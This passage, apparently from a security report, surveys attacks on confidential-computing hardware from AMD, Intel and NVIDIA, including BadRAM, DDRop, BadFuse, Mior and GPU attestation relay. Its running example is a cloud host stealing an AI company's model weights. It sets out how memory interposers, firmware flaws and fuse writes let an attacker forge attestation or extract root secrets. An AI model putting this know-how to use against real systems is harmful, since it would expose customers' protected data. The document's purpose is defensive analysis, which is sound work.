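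2. The attacker launches a version with a backdoor, arranges for its measurement to occupy the same physical location, and replaces it with the copy.

The secure processor decrypts the old value, finds the measurement the customer expects and signs it. In the demonstration, the customer's server then released a disk decryption key to the altered CVM, which leaked it to the hypervisor. In the earlier example, the key to the AI company's weights would leak in the same way.

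A list of approved chips limits what a thief can do with a key stolen through TEE.fail, but it gives no protection if the host uses BadRAM on a listed chip. The attack runs on that machine, so the attestation report shows the identity of an approved chip.

AMD's *Undermining Integrity Features of SEV-SNP with Memory Aliasing* lists third- and fourth-generation EPYC server processors as affected. AMD rated the flaw as medium severity, with high impact on integrity and none on confidentiality. That rating looks too low, because the attack can let the host obtain a customer's disk key.

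The same attack failed on Intel's newer designs, which check for aliases at start-up. When Wilke and co-authors put altered memory modules in a TDX server, it booted but would not start TDX or SGX. On an older server with the scalable version of SGX, enclaves worked only while the protected area was too small to contain aliases of itself, and attempts to read enclave memory from outside returned zeros. Classic SGX had no alias check, but its integrity tree prevented alteration and replay. The researchers could only see which 64-byte lines an enclave wrote to, information that had previously required the expensive bus equipment used by Lee and colleagues.

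The BadRAM attack led AMD to add a start-up check for aliases and a matching flag in the attestation report. AMD also recommends memory modules that lock their size information. It defines the flag to mean that the check has finished since the last reset and found no aliases, so the flag does not cover later changes to the memory. Wilke and co-authors had already warned that a hardware attacker could wait for a check to finish before creating an alias.

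### Battering RAM and aliases that appear later

Battering RAM, published in 2025, evades the alias checks run at startup. Several of the BadRAM researchers built an interposer for DDR4 memory that passes every signal through unchanged while the machine starts, so the checks find nothing. Later, "with just a flip of a switch", as the researchers put it (quoted in The Hacker News, 2025), the interposer begins redirecting protected addresses to memory that the attacker controls.

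KU Leuven, where much of the team works, said the board cost less than 50 euros. The attack affects SEV-SNP and scalable SGX on DDR4 machines. Team member Jo Van Bulck said in a talk abstract published by TU Graz that the work defeats the firmware defences the makers added after the earlier findings.

On SGX, the interposer allowed more than replay. Intel acknowledges that the interposer gave arbitrary read and write access to protected memory, which an attacker could use to target SGX attestation keys. One likely reason is that all enclaves on a processor share an encryption key, as Wilke understands the design. Ciphertext copied from a victim's enclave would then decrypt correctly for an attacker's enclave at the same physical address.

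Intel suggests cryptographic integrity as protection against such attacks, but lists it only for fifth-generation Xeon processors and the Xeon 6 models with performance cores. These processors use DDR5, so owners of the DDR4 servers that Battering RAM targets cannot turn it on. Intel also disclosed that two researchers at Fortanix, a security company, had separately described a possible attack using an interposer that replays old data.

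### DDRop and writes that never arrive

DDR5's redesigned command format makes Battering RAM's address aliasing impractical. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) showed that an attacker can succeed without aliases by stopping a new value from reaching memory, which leaves the old value there for the processor to read.

Their interposer exploits DDR5's error handling. It causes an error in a write command so that the memory module discards the command. The interposer then blocks the alert that the module would normally send back, so the processor continues as though the write had succeeded. The parts cost $159 per set when the team built ten, excluding research and assembly labour. The interposer runs at the memory's full speed, whereas earlier DDR5 interposers had to slow the memory down, which made them easier to notice.

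DDRop works on servers with TDX, scalable SGX or SEV-SNP. The researchers report that they can interfere with protected virtual machines on AMD's platform, but their forged attestation is specific to TDX. According to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026), the team describes the attack as the first to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system, as opposed to reading its data.

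#### From a stale page table to TDX's control data

A page table maps the addresses a program uses to physical locations in memory. In TDX, a trusted piece of Intel software called the TDX module manages the page tables for a CVM's private memory and encrypts them with that CVM's key. TDX does not let the hypervisor edit these tables. When a table needs more space, the hypervisor supplies a page of memory, and the TDX module clears it by writing empty entries.

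The attacker starts with their own CVM and arranges for the page to contain old ciphertext that will decrypt, under that CVM's key, into table entries the attacker has chosen. When the TDX module writes the empty entries, the interposer drops the writes, so the processor finds the attacker's entries in the table and follows them. De Meulemeester and colleagues report that this step works every time. The attacker's CVM can then map its memory onto any physical address in the machine, including the control data that TDX keeps for each CVM, such as the launch measurement and a flag that determines whether the host may debug the CVM.

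In one demonstration, the researchers attacked another customer's CVM. Its control data is encrypted with a different key, so anything they wrote there would decrypt to random bits, with a 50 percent chance of turning the debug flag on. An attacker can keep trying, and if the attempts are independent, at least one of five will succeed about 97 percent of the time. The hypervisor can then copy the victim's memory in unencrypted form through the normal debugging interface, and afterwards restore the control data from a saved copy. The victim keeps running, and its attestation looks the same as before.

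In the other demonstration, they changed the measurement of their own CVM. Its control data is encrypted with the CVM's own key, so they could write any values they chose. They loaded software with a backdoor, replaced its measurement with that of a trusted program, and requested an attestation report. The TDX module produced a valid report containing the false measurement.

The two TDX modes stop different parts of this:

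| What the attacker does | Logical integrity | Cryptographic integrity |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupts another CVM's data or control structures | Works | Blocked |
| Switches another CVM into debug mode and copies its memory | Works | Blocked |
| Forges the measurement of the attacker's own CVM | Works | Works |

Under logical integrity, the bit beside each line records only that some CVM wrote the line, so the bit still has the expected value after a write from the attacker's CVM. Cryptographic integrity detects such a write because a MAC made with one CVM's key fails verification under another's. It does not detect the stale page table, because the table's old contents and old MAC both come from the attacker's own CVM.

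Cryptographic integrity therefore gives a lot of protection to a customer whose CVM is already running, but very little to one about to release a secret. In the AI company's case, a dishonest host could start a false loader with the right measurement and ask the key server for the weights' decryption key, without ever breaking into the genuine loader.

### One visit and control of the host

For DDRop, De Meulemeester and colleagues assume that the attacker controls the BIOS, the firmware that starts the machine, and either the operating system or the hypervisor. That is the usual assumption in confidential computing, so the only extra requirement is one visit to fit the interposer, which takes minutes. After that, the attacker can work entirely through software.

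The visitor could be a data centre employee, a contractor or an official with legal power to demand access. Someone could also fit the board, or swap in an altered module, before the server is delivered. BadRAM is even easier to hide because it changes only the information stored on an ordinary module and leaves no added circuitry. Wilke and co-authors also found two consumer modules with unlocked size information, which software might be able to rewrite without a visit. These modules did not fit the researchers' servers, but AMD accepts in its bulletin that privileged software could carry out the attack on a machine with a non-compliant module.

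A related attack on SEV-SNP needs no physical access. *Mior* (2026) changes the routing inside an AMD processor so that the secure processor's reads and writes go to a device controlled by the attacker instead of to memory. The start-up checks pass, but the data that should set up the memory protections never reaches memory. A malicious hypervisor can then read and alter a CVM's memory or forge its attestation reports. The makers' argument that physical attacks do not scale well does not apply to this attack.

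### What would stop replay

Boot checks are the cheapest remedy and the only one the makers have delivered as an update. They don't need to test every address. Wilke and co-authors describe checking one address bit at a time, by writing a random value to one address and seeing whether it also appears at another that differs only in that bit. This reliably catches a module that reports a false size. It cannot catch an interposer that behaves normally until the check ends, and repeating the check later would help only if the attacker could not tell when it was happening. Even a perfect alias check would not detect DDRop, because that attack creates no aliases.

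Locking the size information more firmly would also help only against BadRAM. Modules up to DDR3 could lock it permanently, but an attacker could still replace the chip that held it.

Cryptographic integrity is worth turning on where the hardware supports it, because it blocks DDRop's published attack on other customers' CVMs. It does not protect against forged attestation.

Restoring freshness for all of memory would address the underlying problem. Wilke and co-authors judge that strong encryption with integrity and freshness would remove almost all the risk from aliasing, although an observer could still learn which addresses a program writes to. They list academic designs that use smaller counters, uneven trees or trees that change shape as needed, and report that industry has adopted none of them.

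A compromise with less overhead would be to give freshness only to the data on which the other protections depend, such as page tables, ownership records and measurements. This data is much smaller than the memory it governs. With 4 KB pages and 8 bytes for each entry, the lowest level of a page table covering 1 TB takes up about 2 GB, which is still more than the old SGX engine protected. Arm's design for confidential computing, known as CCA, partly does this by keeping its most critical data either on the chip or in outside memory with added integrity protection. However, it keeps the table that separates protected memory from the rest in ordinary memory. The BadRAM team could not test CCA because no hardware was available. Partial freshness could block the published ways of forging a measurement, but an attacker could still feed old data to the customer's programs.

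*SecDDR* (2022) proposes another approach, protecting the connection to the memory module. The module would need its own security circuitry to keep count of what passes over the connection, as the processors on Intel's protected link do, and customers would have to trust whoever made the module.

Moving memory inside the processor package removes the exposed connection where an interposer would attach. The attacker would have to open the package and work on its internal wiring, which needs the kind of equipment that Harrison and colleagues associate with attacks on chips. Many AI accelerators already have their main memory in the package. A server processor is harder to build this way because a package has room for much less memory than the slots on a circuit board, and any data that doesn't fit and goes into ordinary modules still needs the same protection. On-package memory could hold the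 page tables and control data while customers' bulk data stays outside, but this would require a new processor design and wouldn't help the servers that data centres already own.

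## Extracting or bypassing the secret at the root of trust

BadRAM and DDRop produced false attestation reports by changing the data that a genuine chip was about to sign. An attacker who has the secret behind the signature can forge an entire report on another computer. In 2026, researchers extracted that secret from an AMD server processor using only software. Others found several new ways to make AMD's secure processor sign false reports without learning the secret.

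### What each secret is worth to a thief

Confidential computing relies on several secrets. If an attacker extracts one, the damage depends on how many machines it covers and whether anyone can replace it.

| Secret | What a thief can do with it | What it covers | Can anyone replace it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workload key, such as the one that decrypts a model's weights | Read the data it protects | Every machine that shares the key | Yes, but the owner cannot recall data that the thief has already copied |
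| Attestation key | Sign false reports in the name of one chip | One chip, on AMD at one firmware version | Yes, on AMD through an update that raises the version number |
| Chip's root secret | Derive all of that chip's attestation keys | One chip, at every firmware version | No, because the factory burns it into the chip |
| Maker's firmware-signing key | Sign malicious firmware that chips accept as genuine | Every chip built to accept that key | Barely, because the chips check against a value in read-only memory |

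Stealing one chip's root secret can do far more harm than the table suggests. As with the key stolen in TEE.fail, a key server that accepts any genuine chip will accept an attestation forged in that chip's name.

Some makers also put the same secret into every chip of a model, so anyone who extracts it from one chip has it for all of them. AMD did this with a key in its third-generation EPYC server processors, known as Milan, and that key became the starting point for the software attack.

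### How AMD ties keys to firmware versions

In AMD's earliest confidential computing chips, each processor signed its reports with one fixed key. An attacker could load old firmware with a known bug, use the bug to take the key, and then sign reports claiming the latest firmware. Updates did not prevent this because they did not change the key. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, explain how AMD redesigned the key for SEV-SNP to solve the problem.

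Each chip now has a random 256-bit root seed in its fuses, which are tiny links that a pulse of high voltage can permanently change. When the machine starts, the boot ROM (the secure processor's first code, which nobody can alter after manufacture) hashes the root seed repeatedly. It hashes more times for older firmware, and passes on only the result:

seed for version v = the root seed, hashed (255 − v) times

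Version numbers run from 0 to 255. The real calculation has further stages, because the secure processor's bootloader, its SEV firmware and the main processor's microcode each have a version number, and the result for one layer feeds into the next. Every stage relies on a hash that is easy to compute but impractical to reverse.

Consider a toy chain whose highest possible version is 4. AMD has released three versions so far:

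- seed 3 = hash of the root seed
- seed 2 = hash of seed 3
- seed 1 = hash of seed 2

Suppose version 1 has a serious bug. Attackers load it, take control of the secure processor and read seed 1, which lets them sign reports only for version 1. The AI company's key server requires version 3, so it rejects those reports. To sign one it would accept, the attackers would have to reverse the hash twice.

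| Seed the attacker has | Version 1 reports | Version 2 reports | Version 3 reports | Version 4 reports (not yet released) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed 1 | Yes | No | No | No |
| Seed 2 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Seed 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Root seed | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Newer seeds also give access to older ones. AMD intended this so that a provider can go back to an earlier version and still produce valid reports. The root seed gives access to the seeds for all versions, including firmware that AMD has not written yet, so no update can restore security after an attacker steals the root seed.

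### MilanLaunchy and BadFuse

Shen and Qin extracted the root seed from Milan processors, the first generation with SEV-SNP. Their first attack, MilanLaunchy, runs the attacker's code on the secure processor, and their second, BadFuse, uses that access to get the seed.

MilanLaunchy exploits a mistake in how AMD signed firmware for its Milan chips. When the firmware is encrypted, AMD's signature covers the encrypted version instead of the decrypted code that the chip runs. The chip reads the decryption key from the same flash memory as the firmware and checks it with a symmetric method, in which anyone who can verify a value can also create one. AMD used the same secret for this check in every Milan chip, so an attacker who has that secret can substitute a different decryption key. The firmware still has a valid AMD signature, but it decrypts into something AMD never wrote. Shen and Qin used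 this to load a complete bootloader of their own, after which the server's operating system starts as usual.

AMD's first Zen generation signed the decrypted code, and its Zen 4 and Zen 5 processors check a hash of it, so MilanLaunchy does not work on any of them.

AMD had disclosed the underlying flaw in 2021. It could not change the boot ROM, so it stopped distributing encrypted firmware and raised the bootloader's version number. Milan does not prevent downgrades, so a host can still load the old firmware, but the hash chain then provides only an old seed. Shen and Qin accept that this fix was cryptographically sound.

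BadFuse defeats the fix by going after the fuses. The boot ROM locks the secret ones against reading before any updatable firmware runs, and the lock works. But the circuit that blows fuses is separate, and Shen and Qin found that firmware could use it to write to the secret ones. Firmware has a legitimate reason to blow some fuses, because a server manufacturer can permanently restrict a processor to its own signed start-up software. They found two ways to exploit the missing write protection:

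- One set of fuses can hold the hash of an alternative public key, which the boot ROM uses in preference to AMD's. An attacker who writes their own key there can sign firmware labelled version 255. By the formula above, the chip hashes the root seed zero times for that version, which amounts to handing it over.
- Alternatively, the attacker can write to the seed itself and watch the effect. A fuse can go from 0 to 1 but not back, so setting one bit changes the chip's attestation key only if the bit was 0. Repeating this for all 256 bits, with a restart each time, reveals the original seed.

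The bit-by-bit method destroys the chip's copy of the seed, so the chip's later reports no longer match AMD's certificate. The attacker can still sign with the original seed on any computer. AMD had designed an error check that would have detected such changes, but did not enable it for the seed.

AMD's two responses are hard to reconcile with the purpose of the hash chain. AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (2026), published on 12 May, describes a legacy attack that the company mitigated in 2021 and says it is "not possible on modern firmware". This is correct, but a malicious host chooses which firmware to load. Shen and Qin report that AMD replied to BadFuse by saying an internal expert "doesn't believe any action is necessary", because the attack depends on MilanLaunchy and therefore on a known flaw. But AMD introduced versioned keys so that an attacker with full control of old firmware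 still could not forge reports about new firmware. BadFuse breaks that guarantee, so its reliance on an old flaw is little reason to dismiss it.

Shen and Qin claim the result for Milan "at least". BadFuse requires running code on the secure processor, so later generations would be at risk only if their fuses are also writable and someone finds another way to run code there. The second condition is plausible because, in August 2026, AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) disclosed a separate attack, also reported by Shen, that could run code on the secure processors of third- to fifth-generation EPYC chips. That attack requires physical access, and AMD has released fixes. Nobody has publicly shown that it exposes the root seed on the newer chips.

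### False reports without the seed

Other attacks interfere with the secure processor's work without extracting the seed. A modern AMD processor consists of several pieces of silicon joined by a network called Infinity Fabric, which carries data between the cores, the secure processor, memory and attached devices. The motherboard maker's firmware configures the routes when the machine starts, because only it has complete information about what is attached. *Overview of Interconnect Corruption Attacks (XCA)* points out that the secure processor relies on this network to deliver its reads and writes to the right place, even though the host controls the firmware, which AMD treats as untrusted.

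Most of these attacks target the reverse map table, which records page owners, or the data that the secure processor keeps about each CVM. In 2025, *RMPocalypse* showed that a single write to the table at the wrong moment could defeat SEV-SNP on Zen 3, 4 and 5. *FABRICKED*, by Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, then showed that routes meant for devices take priority over routes meant for memory. Malicious start-up firmware could therefore divert the writes that set up the table, leaving it in its blank initial state. The secure processor finished the setup without detecting an error, and the researchers could forge attestation reports and switch on debugging in a victim's CVM.

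In *BreakFAST*, Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde (2026) redirected one of the secure processor's ordinary writes to the registers that configure the chip. Only the secure processor has permission to change many of these registers, and the redirected write had that permission. The researchers used this to turn off the protection that keeps attached devices out of a CVM's memory.

In Schlüter and Shinde's *Staleus* (2026), the writes go to the right address, but the secure processor no longer gets recent data from the main cores' caches. It reads old values from memory instead, and the cores can later overwrite what it has written. This is the freshness problem from the previous section, but the attack doesn't need an interposer. AMD's *ASP non-Coherent Memory Access* lists fourth- and fifth-generation EPYC processors as affected.

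Mior, the attack mentioned earlier that sends the secure processor's traffic to a device, came out of the same line of work. The device was a graphics card, according to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026). The researchers think the secure processor reads back what it has written, and a graphics card can return the expected values from its own memory. They turned on debugging in a protected CVM in all 1,000 attempts. In another test, they copied a harmless CVM's measurement into a malicious one, whose reports then described the harmless software. Both tests worked with ciphertext hiding enabled. The researchers ran Mior on only one Zen 5 processor, but consider Zen 3 and Zen 4 potentially affected.

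AMD cannot exclude these attacks from its threat model as it does physical ones. *AMD SEV-SNP Attestation* (Powell, 2022), an AMD presentation, lists a cloud provider that can "misconfigure the platform" and install malicious devices among the threats the design must address. AMD accepted both BreakFAST and Staleus as in scope.

The damage from this kind of attack is also easier to limit than the damage from a stolen root seed. The attacker has to control the machine that produces the false report and does not get a key to use elsewhere. Once AMD releases a fix with a higher version number, customers can insist on that version, and the hash chain prevents a machine with older firmware from reporting the new one. Until then, every affected machine is vulnerable to its host and, as with BadRAM, a list of approved chips does not help. For Mior, AMD lists secure-processor firmware dated 12 August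 2026 but planned to give server makers the accompanying platform firmware only in December.

### Guards and locked cages

Guards and locked cages make it harder to fit an interposer, but they don't stop attacks through the host's software. Shen and Qin wrote their altered firmware to the flash memory through the baseboard management controller, a small computer on the motherboard that lets administrators manage a server remotely. An intruder who controlled the provider's management systems could do the same from another country.

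Such an attack also scales better than a physical one. An attacker who has prepared malicious firmware for one server model can install it on every machine of that model they control. Mior is a partial exception because it needs a suitable device, but AI servers already contain graphics processors.

For workstation processors that share Milan's flaw, AMD recommends controls that prevent unauthorised changes to the flash memory. These help an owner keep intruders out, but they don't help the AI company in the earlier example, which rents its server and has to take the provider's word that the controls are in place. If the provider is the attacker, it can rewrite the flash memory itself.

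Software can also steal workload keys without attacking attestation. *SKYFALL*, another attack published in November 2026, reads data left in an AMD processor's cache. The Hacker News reports that the team recovered a disk-encryption key from a test CVM, though they had modified the CVM's software to pause with the key in place. A real attacker would instead have to use a known technique for running the victim one step at a time.

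### Voltage glitching

Before BadFuse, attackers got AMD's root secrets with a voltage glitch. A processor's circuits need a steady voltage to finish each step on time. A brief, well-timed dip can make one step go wrong without crashing the chip. If that step checks a firmware signature, the chip may accept firmware it should reject.

In 2021, Buhren and colleagues used this method against AMD's secure processor. According to Shen and Qin, they injected commands on the link that controls the processor's voltage while the boot ROM was checking a signature. The chip then loaded their firmware, labelled with the highest possible version number, and they extracted root secrets from Zen 1, Zen 2 and Zen 3 processors. The hash chain did not stop them, for the same reason that it does not stop someone who can sign version 255. Researchers later used similar techniques on consumer processors to break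 a security module that runs as firmware on the same secure processor.

Glitching suits an attacker who owns a server and wants to steal its seed. The attacker has to open the case, and Shen and Qin note that glitching typically leaves the secure processor in an incomplete state. That would be a drawback on a machine that has to keep serving customers, but it doesn't matter for stealing a secret, which takes only one success. BadFuse later extracted the same seed from Milan without opening the case, so it was too optimistic to treat the 2021 result as a purely physical risk.

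AMD still places glitching outside the SEV-SNP threat model. It nevertheless released updates to fix the physical attack disclosed in August 2026, and described them as an extra layer of defence.

Designers can make glitching harder by repeating important checks, so that an attacker has to disturb several steps. Bellemare (2024), in *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs*, proposes combining such redundancy with masking, which splits a secret into random parts so that no single part reveals it. Some smartphone chips are already designed to resist this kind of interference, but Bellemare points out that attackers have broken into them anyway, so these measures make attacks harder without ruling them out.

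### Opening the chip

The most direct approach is to remove the chip's packaging (decapsulation) and work on the silicon. An attacker can then photograph stored secrets under a powerful microscope, place fine probes on internal wires to read signals, or use a focused ion beam to cut and reconnect the wiring. Bellemare warns that fuses are prone to imaging attacks. The read lock that stops AMD's firmware from reading the seed does not prevent imaging, and the attack can succeed even if it destroys the chip.

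The cost of doing this on a current server processor is much less clear than the cost of attacking the memory bus, for which researchers have published parts lists. Bellemare called for work to identify the precise costs of physical attacks so that designers of systems that rely on TEEs could take them into account. Harrison and colleagues' comparison of attacks on boards and chips gives only a rough idea of the cost.

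Some of these methods are much harder than others on advanced chips. Probing a live signal means finding one wire among those connecting billions of transistors, often beneath many layers of metal, and reaching it without breaking the circuit. Reading fuses is probably easier, because the attacker can practise on spare chips and work with the target switched off. A fuse must also be large enough to carry the pulse that blows it, so it cannot shrink as far as the smallest transistors. This reasoning is based on how the parts work, not on a demonstrated attack on a Milan or later seed. The published extractions used glitches or software, and an attacker who could use either would have little reason to pay for an ion beam.

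A chip can avoid storing a seed by using a physical unclonable function (PUF), a circuit that derives a key from random manufacturing variation in that individual chip. The chip recreates the key each time it powers up, so an attacker has no pattern of fuses to photograph. For most designs, researchers also expect probing to disturb the variation and destroy the key. The circuit's output is slightly noisy, so the chip must correct errors. Bellemare considers PUFs promising but says their limits need more study. A PUF would do little against malicious firmware that can read the recreated key.

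### Cryptography fixed in silicon

Everything so far assumes that the signature algorithms are sound. If a large quantum computer or an advance in mathematics weakens them, the chips already in data centres will be difficult to repair.

On Milan, the boot ROM contains a hash of AMD's public key and accepts firmware that carries a valid RSA signature. Because firmware produces the attestation reports, AMD could probably move them to a stronger signature algorithm with an update, and it could derive the new signing keys from the existing root seed. But the reports would still be no more secure than RSA, because the boot ROM would continue to accept RSA-signed firmware. Someone able to forge an RSA signature could sign malicious firmware, label it version 255, and receive the root seed, from which they could derive the new signing keys.

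AMD has already dealt with a faulty signature check in read-only code. The check was in the loader for microcode, the low-level instructions that control how the main cores work, and the flaw could let an administrator load a malicious version. AMD rated it high severity and released new microcode to block the attack. On some platforms, it also released secure-processor firmware so that customers could confirm the fix from the attestation report. AMD could make this repair because it still had another way to deliver trustworthy code. If a check in the secure processor's boot ROM were broken, there would be no earlier stage from which to fix it.

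Chip makers can build in spare keys. The fuse map that Shen and Qin reconstructed has a few bits that appear to be for retiring public keys, as well as space for an alternative key. This could help if AMD's signing key were stolen, but a new key would still use the same algorithm, and each spare key must also be protected. BadFuse's first method works because the alternative key can replace AMD's. Shen and Qin recommend removing that feature from processors with SEV-SNP, which would block this method but might also remove a way to recover from a stolen signing key.

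They also discuss deriving each chip's attestation key from a hash of the actual firmware instead of only its version number. Malicious firmware would then get a key that AMD has not certified, even if it passed the signature check. However, a provider could no longer roll back to an older version in the way AMD intended, and AMD could not release several builds under one version number. The change would also need a new boot ROM, so it could protect only future chips.

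### What revocation can reach

The hash chain lets AMD replace a stolen attestation key. AMD raises the version number, the chip gets a new key, and customers stop accepting the old version. This works only if AMD raises the number, and in its fix for the August 2026 attack, AMD left Milan's bootloader version unchanged and relied on a flag in the attestation report to show that the fix was present. If the other version numbers also stayed the same, a thief who had taken a key before the update could still use it to sign a report with the flag set.

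Raising the version number does not help after a root seed is stolen, so AMD or its customers can only refuse the chip. This is easy if they know which chip is compromised, because its certificate identifies it, but a thief who extracts a seed from their own server has no reason to tell anyone. Refusing the chip is harder when it uses the alternative signing keys that AMD offers to cloud providers, which do not identify the chip. Shen and Qin explain that the provider's key reaches the chip over a channel protected by the chip's own versioned key. In principle, a thief with the root seed could therefore get the provider's key too, and revoking that key would also affect the provider's uncompromised machines.

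The remaining option is to refuse the whole Milan generation. This is technically easy, because AMD certifies each processor family separately and a key server can stop accepting that family, but it is commercially difficult. A blockchain network that admits anybody's hardware would shut out every honest member with a Milan server, and a cloud provider would have machines it could no longer offer for confidential work. An AI company protecting valuable weights has less to lose, since it can rent newer processors. Anyone with a second-hand Milan server may be able to forge a report for any firmware version, so the company should not release its decryption key to a Milan server unless the chip is on a short list and the company has good reason to trust whoever has controlled it.

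## How a broken processor undermines the GPU's attestation

Large AI models do nearly all of their calculations on GPUs. In the earlier example, the AI company's loader decrypts the weights in the processor's protected memory and then sends them to a GPU, which also has to keep them secret from the host. NVIDIA introduced confidential computing for GPUs with its Hopper generation, which includes the H100. Customers can use it without changing their programs, but NVIDIA has published little about how it works inside. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs much of the design by intercepting traffic between NVIDIA's software and an H100, reading the open-source parts of the driver and comparing the results with NVIDIA's patents.

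In confidential computing mode, an H100 has to work with a CVM on a processor such as Intel's or AMD's, and the CVM holds the keys to all data that passes between it and the GPU. An attacker who has broken the processor can therefore get the model weights without finding any flaw in the GPU.

### The GPU's root of trust and its report

An H100 contains several small processors that manage the chip and don't run AI calculations. One of them, the Foundation Security Processor, starts from read-only code and checks NVIDIA's signature on its own firmware. Some systems have a separate security chip that also checks this firmware. The Foundation Security Processor then checks the firmware for the GPU System Processor, which handles initialisation and commands. The driver in the CVM supplies that firmware through unprotected memory, so a malicious host could alter it in transit, but the altered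 firmware would fail the signature check.

NVIDIA burns a unique Device Identity Key into each GPU during manufacture. At start-up, the GPU derives an attestation key from its fused secret and measurements of its firmware, then signs that key's certificate with the identity key. This resembles the change that Shen and Qin discuss for AMD, in which the attestation key depends on the firmware's contents and not only its version number. But the identity key never changes, and anyone who extracted it could certify their own attestation keys, so it is about as valuable to an attacker as AMD's root seed.

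A program in the CVM then checks the GPU:

1. It follows the chain of certificates up to NVIDIA's root, using its own copy of the root certificate in case someone has tampered with the driver. It also asks an NVIDIA online service whether any certificate has been revoked.
2. It fetches the GPU's attestation report, which has 64 records with hashes of firmware and configuration, and checks the signature.
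3. It compares the hashes with lists of expected values signed by NVIDIA.

If everything matches, the user can mark the GPU as ready for work.

Confidential mode also turns on a firewall that hides most of the GPU's control registers and a protected region of its memory from the host. Gu and colleagues tested the firewall by reading about 4.2 million register positions. Roughly 333,000 returned a non-zero value in ordinary mode, compared with 1,042 in confidential mode. NVIDIA does not document what most of the registers do, and the researchers want the company to explain why those 1,042 have to stay visible.

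### The encrypted session

The processor and GPU communicate over PCIe, the standard connection for add-in devices. NVIDIA assumes that an attacker can read and alter this traffic. The GPU System Processor and the driver in the CVM therefore use a standard protocol to agree on a shared secret, from which they derive 44 keys on an H100. Different keys cover different directions and kinds of traffic.

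To send weights to the GPU, the CVM encrypts them into a staging buffer in memory that the host can also read. The GPU fetches the ciphertext and decrypts it into its protected region. Each channel feeds a changing counter into the encryption, as on Intel's link between processors, so the connection to the GPU is better protected against repeats and replay than the sending processor's memory modules.

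Gu and colleagues found that NVIDIA encrypts the contents of each command sent to the GPU System Processor but leaves most of the bookkeeping around it readable. A host could follow which stage a command had reached. It might also make the GPU skip, repeat or reorder commands by changing the pointers that mark positions in the command queue. The researchers reported this to NVIDIA and recommended encrypting the bookkeeping too. They could not assess the path used by CUDA, NVIDIA's main programming system, because too much of its software is closed-source.

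### Memory inside the package

The weights have to be unencrypted in the GPU's memory so that the GPU can calculate with them, but this memory is much harder to reach than the processor's. An H100's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacks of memory chips inside the same package as the GPU, so there is no socket where someone could fit an interposer.

Gu and colleagues note that opening the package to probe it is likely to permanently damage the silicon. That risk is a stronger deterrent to stealing weights from HBM than to stealing a secret held in fuses. A thief can photograph fuses on a dead chip, but HBM loses its contents without power, so a thief who breaks the GPU while opening it also loses the weights.

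NVIDIA's threat model excludes package probing and denial of service. It includes an attacker who taps the PCIe connection, installs different firmware on the GPU, moves the GPU from one CVM to another or physically removes it. Excluding package probing is easier to defend than Intel's and AMD's exclusion of attacks on the memory bus, which hobbyists can reach with second-hand equipment. But the weights pass through the processor's memory on their way to the GPU, so a thief can attack the memory bus instead of the GPU.

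### Why the GPU's report depends on the processor's

The customer's trust in the GPU rests on a chain of premises:

1. The customer's key server gives the decryption key to software in the CVM, not directly to the GPU. NVIDIA describes this arrangement in its own guidance, where an attestation service verifies the hardware before releasing a model's decryption keys to the guest.
2. That software decrypts the weights, checks the GPU's report and holds the session keys. The customer relies on it to send the weights only to a GPU that passed.
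3. The customer knows what the software is, and that it is running in a CVM, only because the processor signed a report.
4. If an attacker can forge the processor's report, the software could be anything. It can keep a copy of the weights, ignore the result of the GPU check, or send the weights to a GPU with no protection at all.

Gu and colleagues also conclude that any compromise of the CVM effectively undermines the GPU's protection. In the design they describe, the CVM checks the GPU, but the GPU has no way to check the CVM, so it encrypts its traffic for whoever set up the session, even if that is an attacker.

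Each kind of processor attack from the previous sections breaks this chain. TEE.fail and BadFuse let an attacker sign reports for software that never ran in a CVM. BadRAM, DDRop and Mior can make a genuine processor attest to the wrong software. When debugging is turned on in a victim's CVM, the approved loader still runs and its check of the GPU is genuine, but the host can copy the CVM's memory, which contains the session keys and, while the loader is working, the unencrypted weights.

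The dependence also affects proof of what a machine ran. The GPU's report covers its firmware and configuration, but not which model it trained or which data it used. In a system such as PAL\*M, that evidence comes from software in the CVM. An owner who can forge the processor's report could fabricate that evidence, even if every GPU is genuine.

### A report borrowed from another computer

TEE.fail demonstrates the problem on dstack, Phala's toolkit for running packaged applications inside TDX. After stealing an Intel attestation key, Chuang and colleagues could present another computer's NVIDIA attestation as their own. They tried this with two applications, a host for interactive programming notebooks and a front end for a language model. Both passed NVIDIA's attestation while running without any TEE protection.

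| | Honest server | Server in the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Processor's report | Comes from the processor running the CVM | Forged with a stolen key |
| GPU's report | Comes from the GPU attached to the CVM | Comes from a genuine GPU in another computer |
| Result of checking both | Pass | Pass |
| Where the work runs | In the CVM and the protected GPU | Outside any TEE, where the operator can read it |

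This is a relay attack, in which one machine supplies a valid attestation while the work runs on another. It needs no flaw in the GPU's cryptography, because the GPU that signs the attestation is genuine and runs the correct firmware.

The GPU's report, as Gu and colleagues describe it, identifies the GPU and its firmware but not the CVM that the GPU serves. The customer therefore has to infer that the processor's report and the GPU's report belong together. Normally that inference is sound because the approved software in the CVM requests the report from its own GPU. If the processor's report is forged, the approved software may not be running, and nothing else links the two reports.

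Including a new random number in each request doesn't solve this, because an attacker can pass the number to the other computer and return the answer. The GPU's certificate identifies the individual chip, so a customer who kept records might notice two servers using the same GPU's certificate at once. An attacker could avoid this by using each borrowed GPU for only one server.

### What Blackwell and Vera Rubin change

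The largest models need several GPUs, which constantly exchange intermediate results over NVLink, NVIDIA's high-speed connection between GPUs. Gu and colleagues could test only one H100 at a time because their server did not support confidential computing across several. Blackwell GPUs, the generation after Hopper, can encrypt NVLink traffic as well as PCIe traffic.

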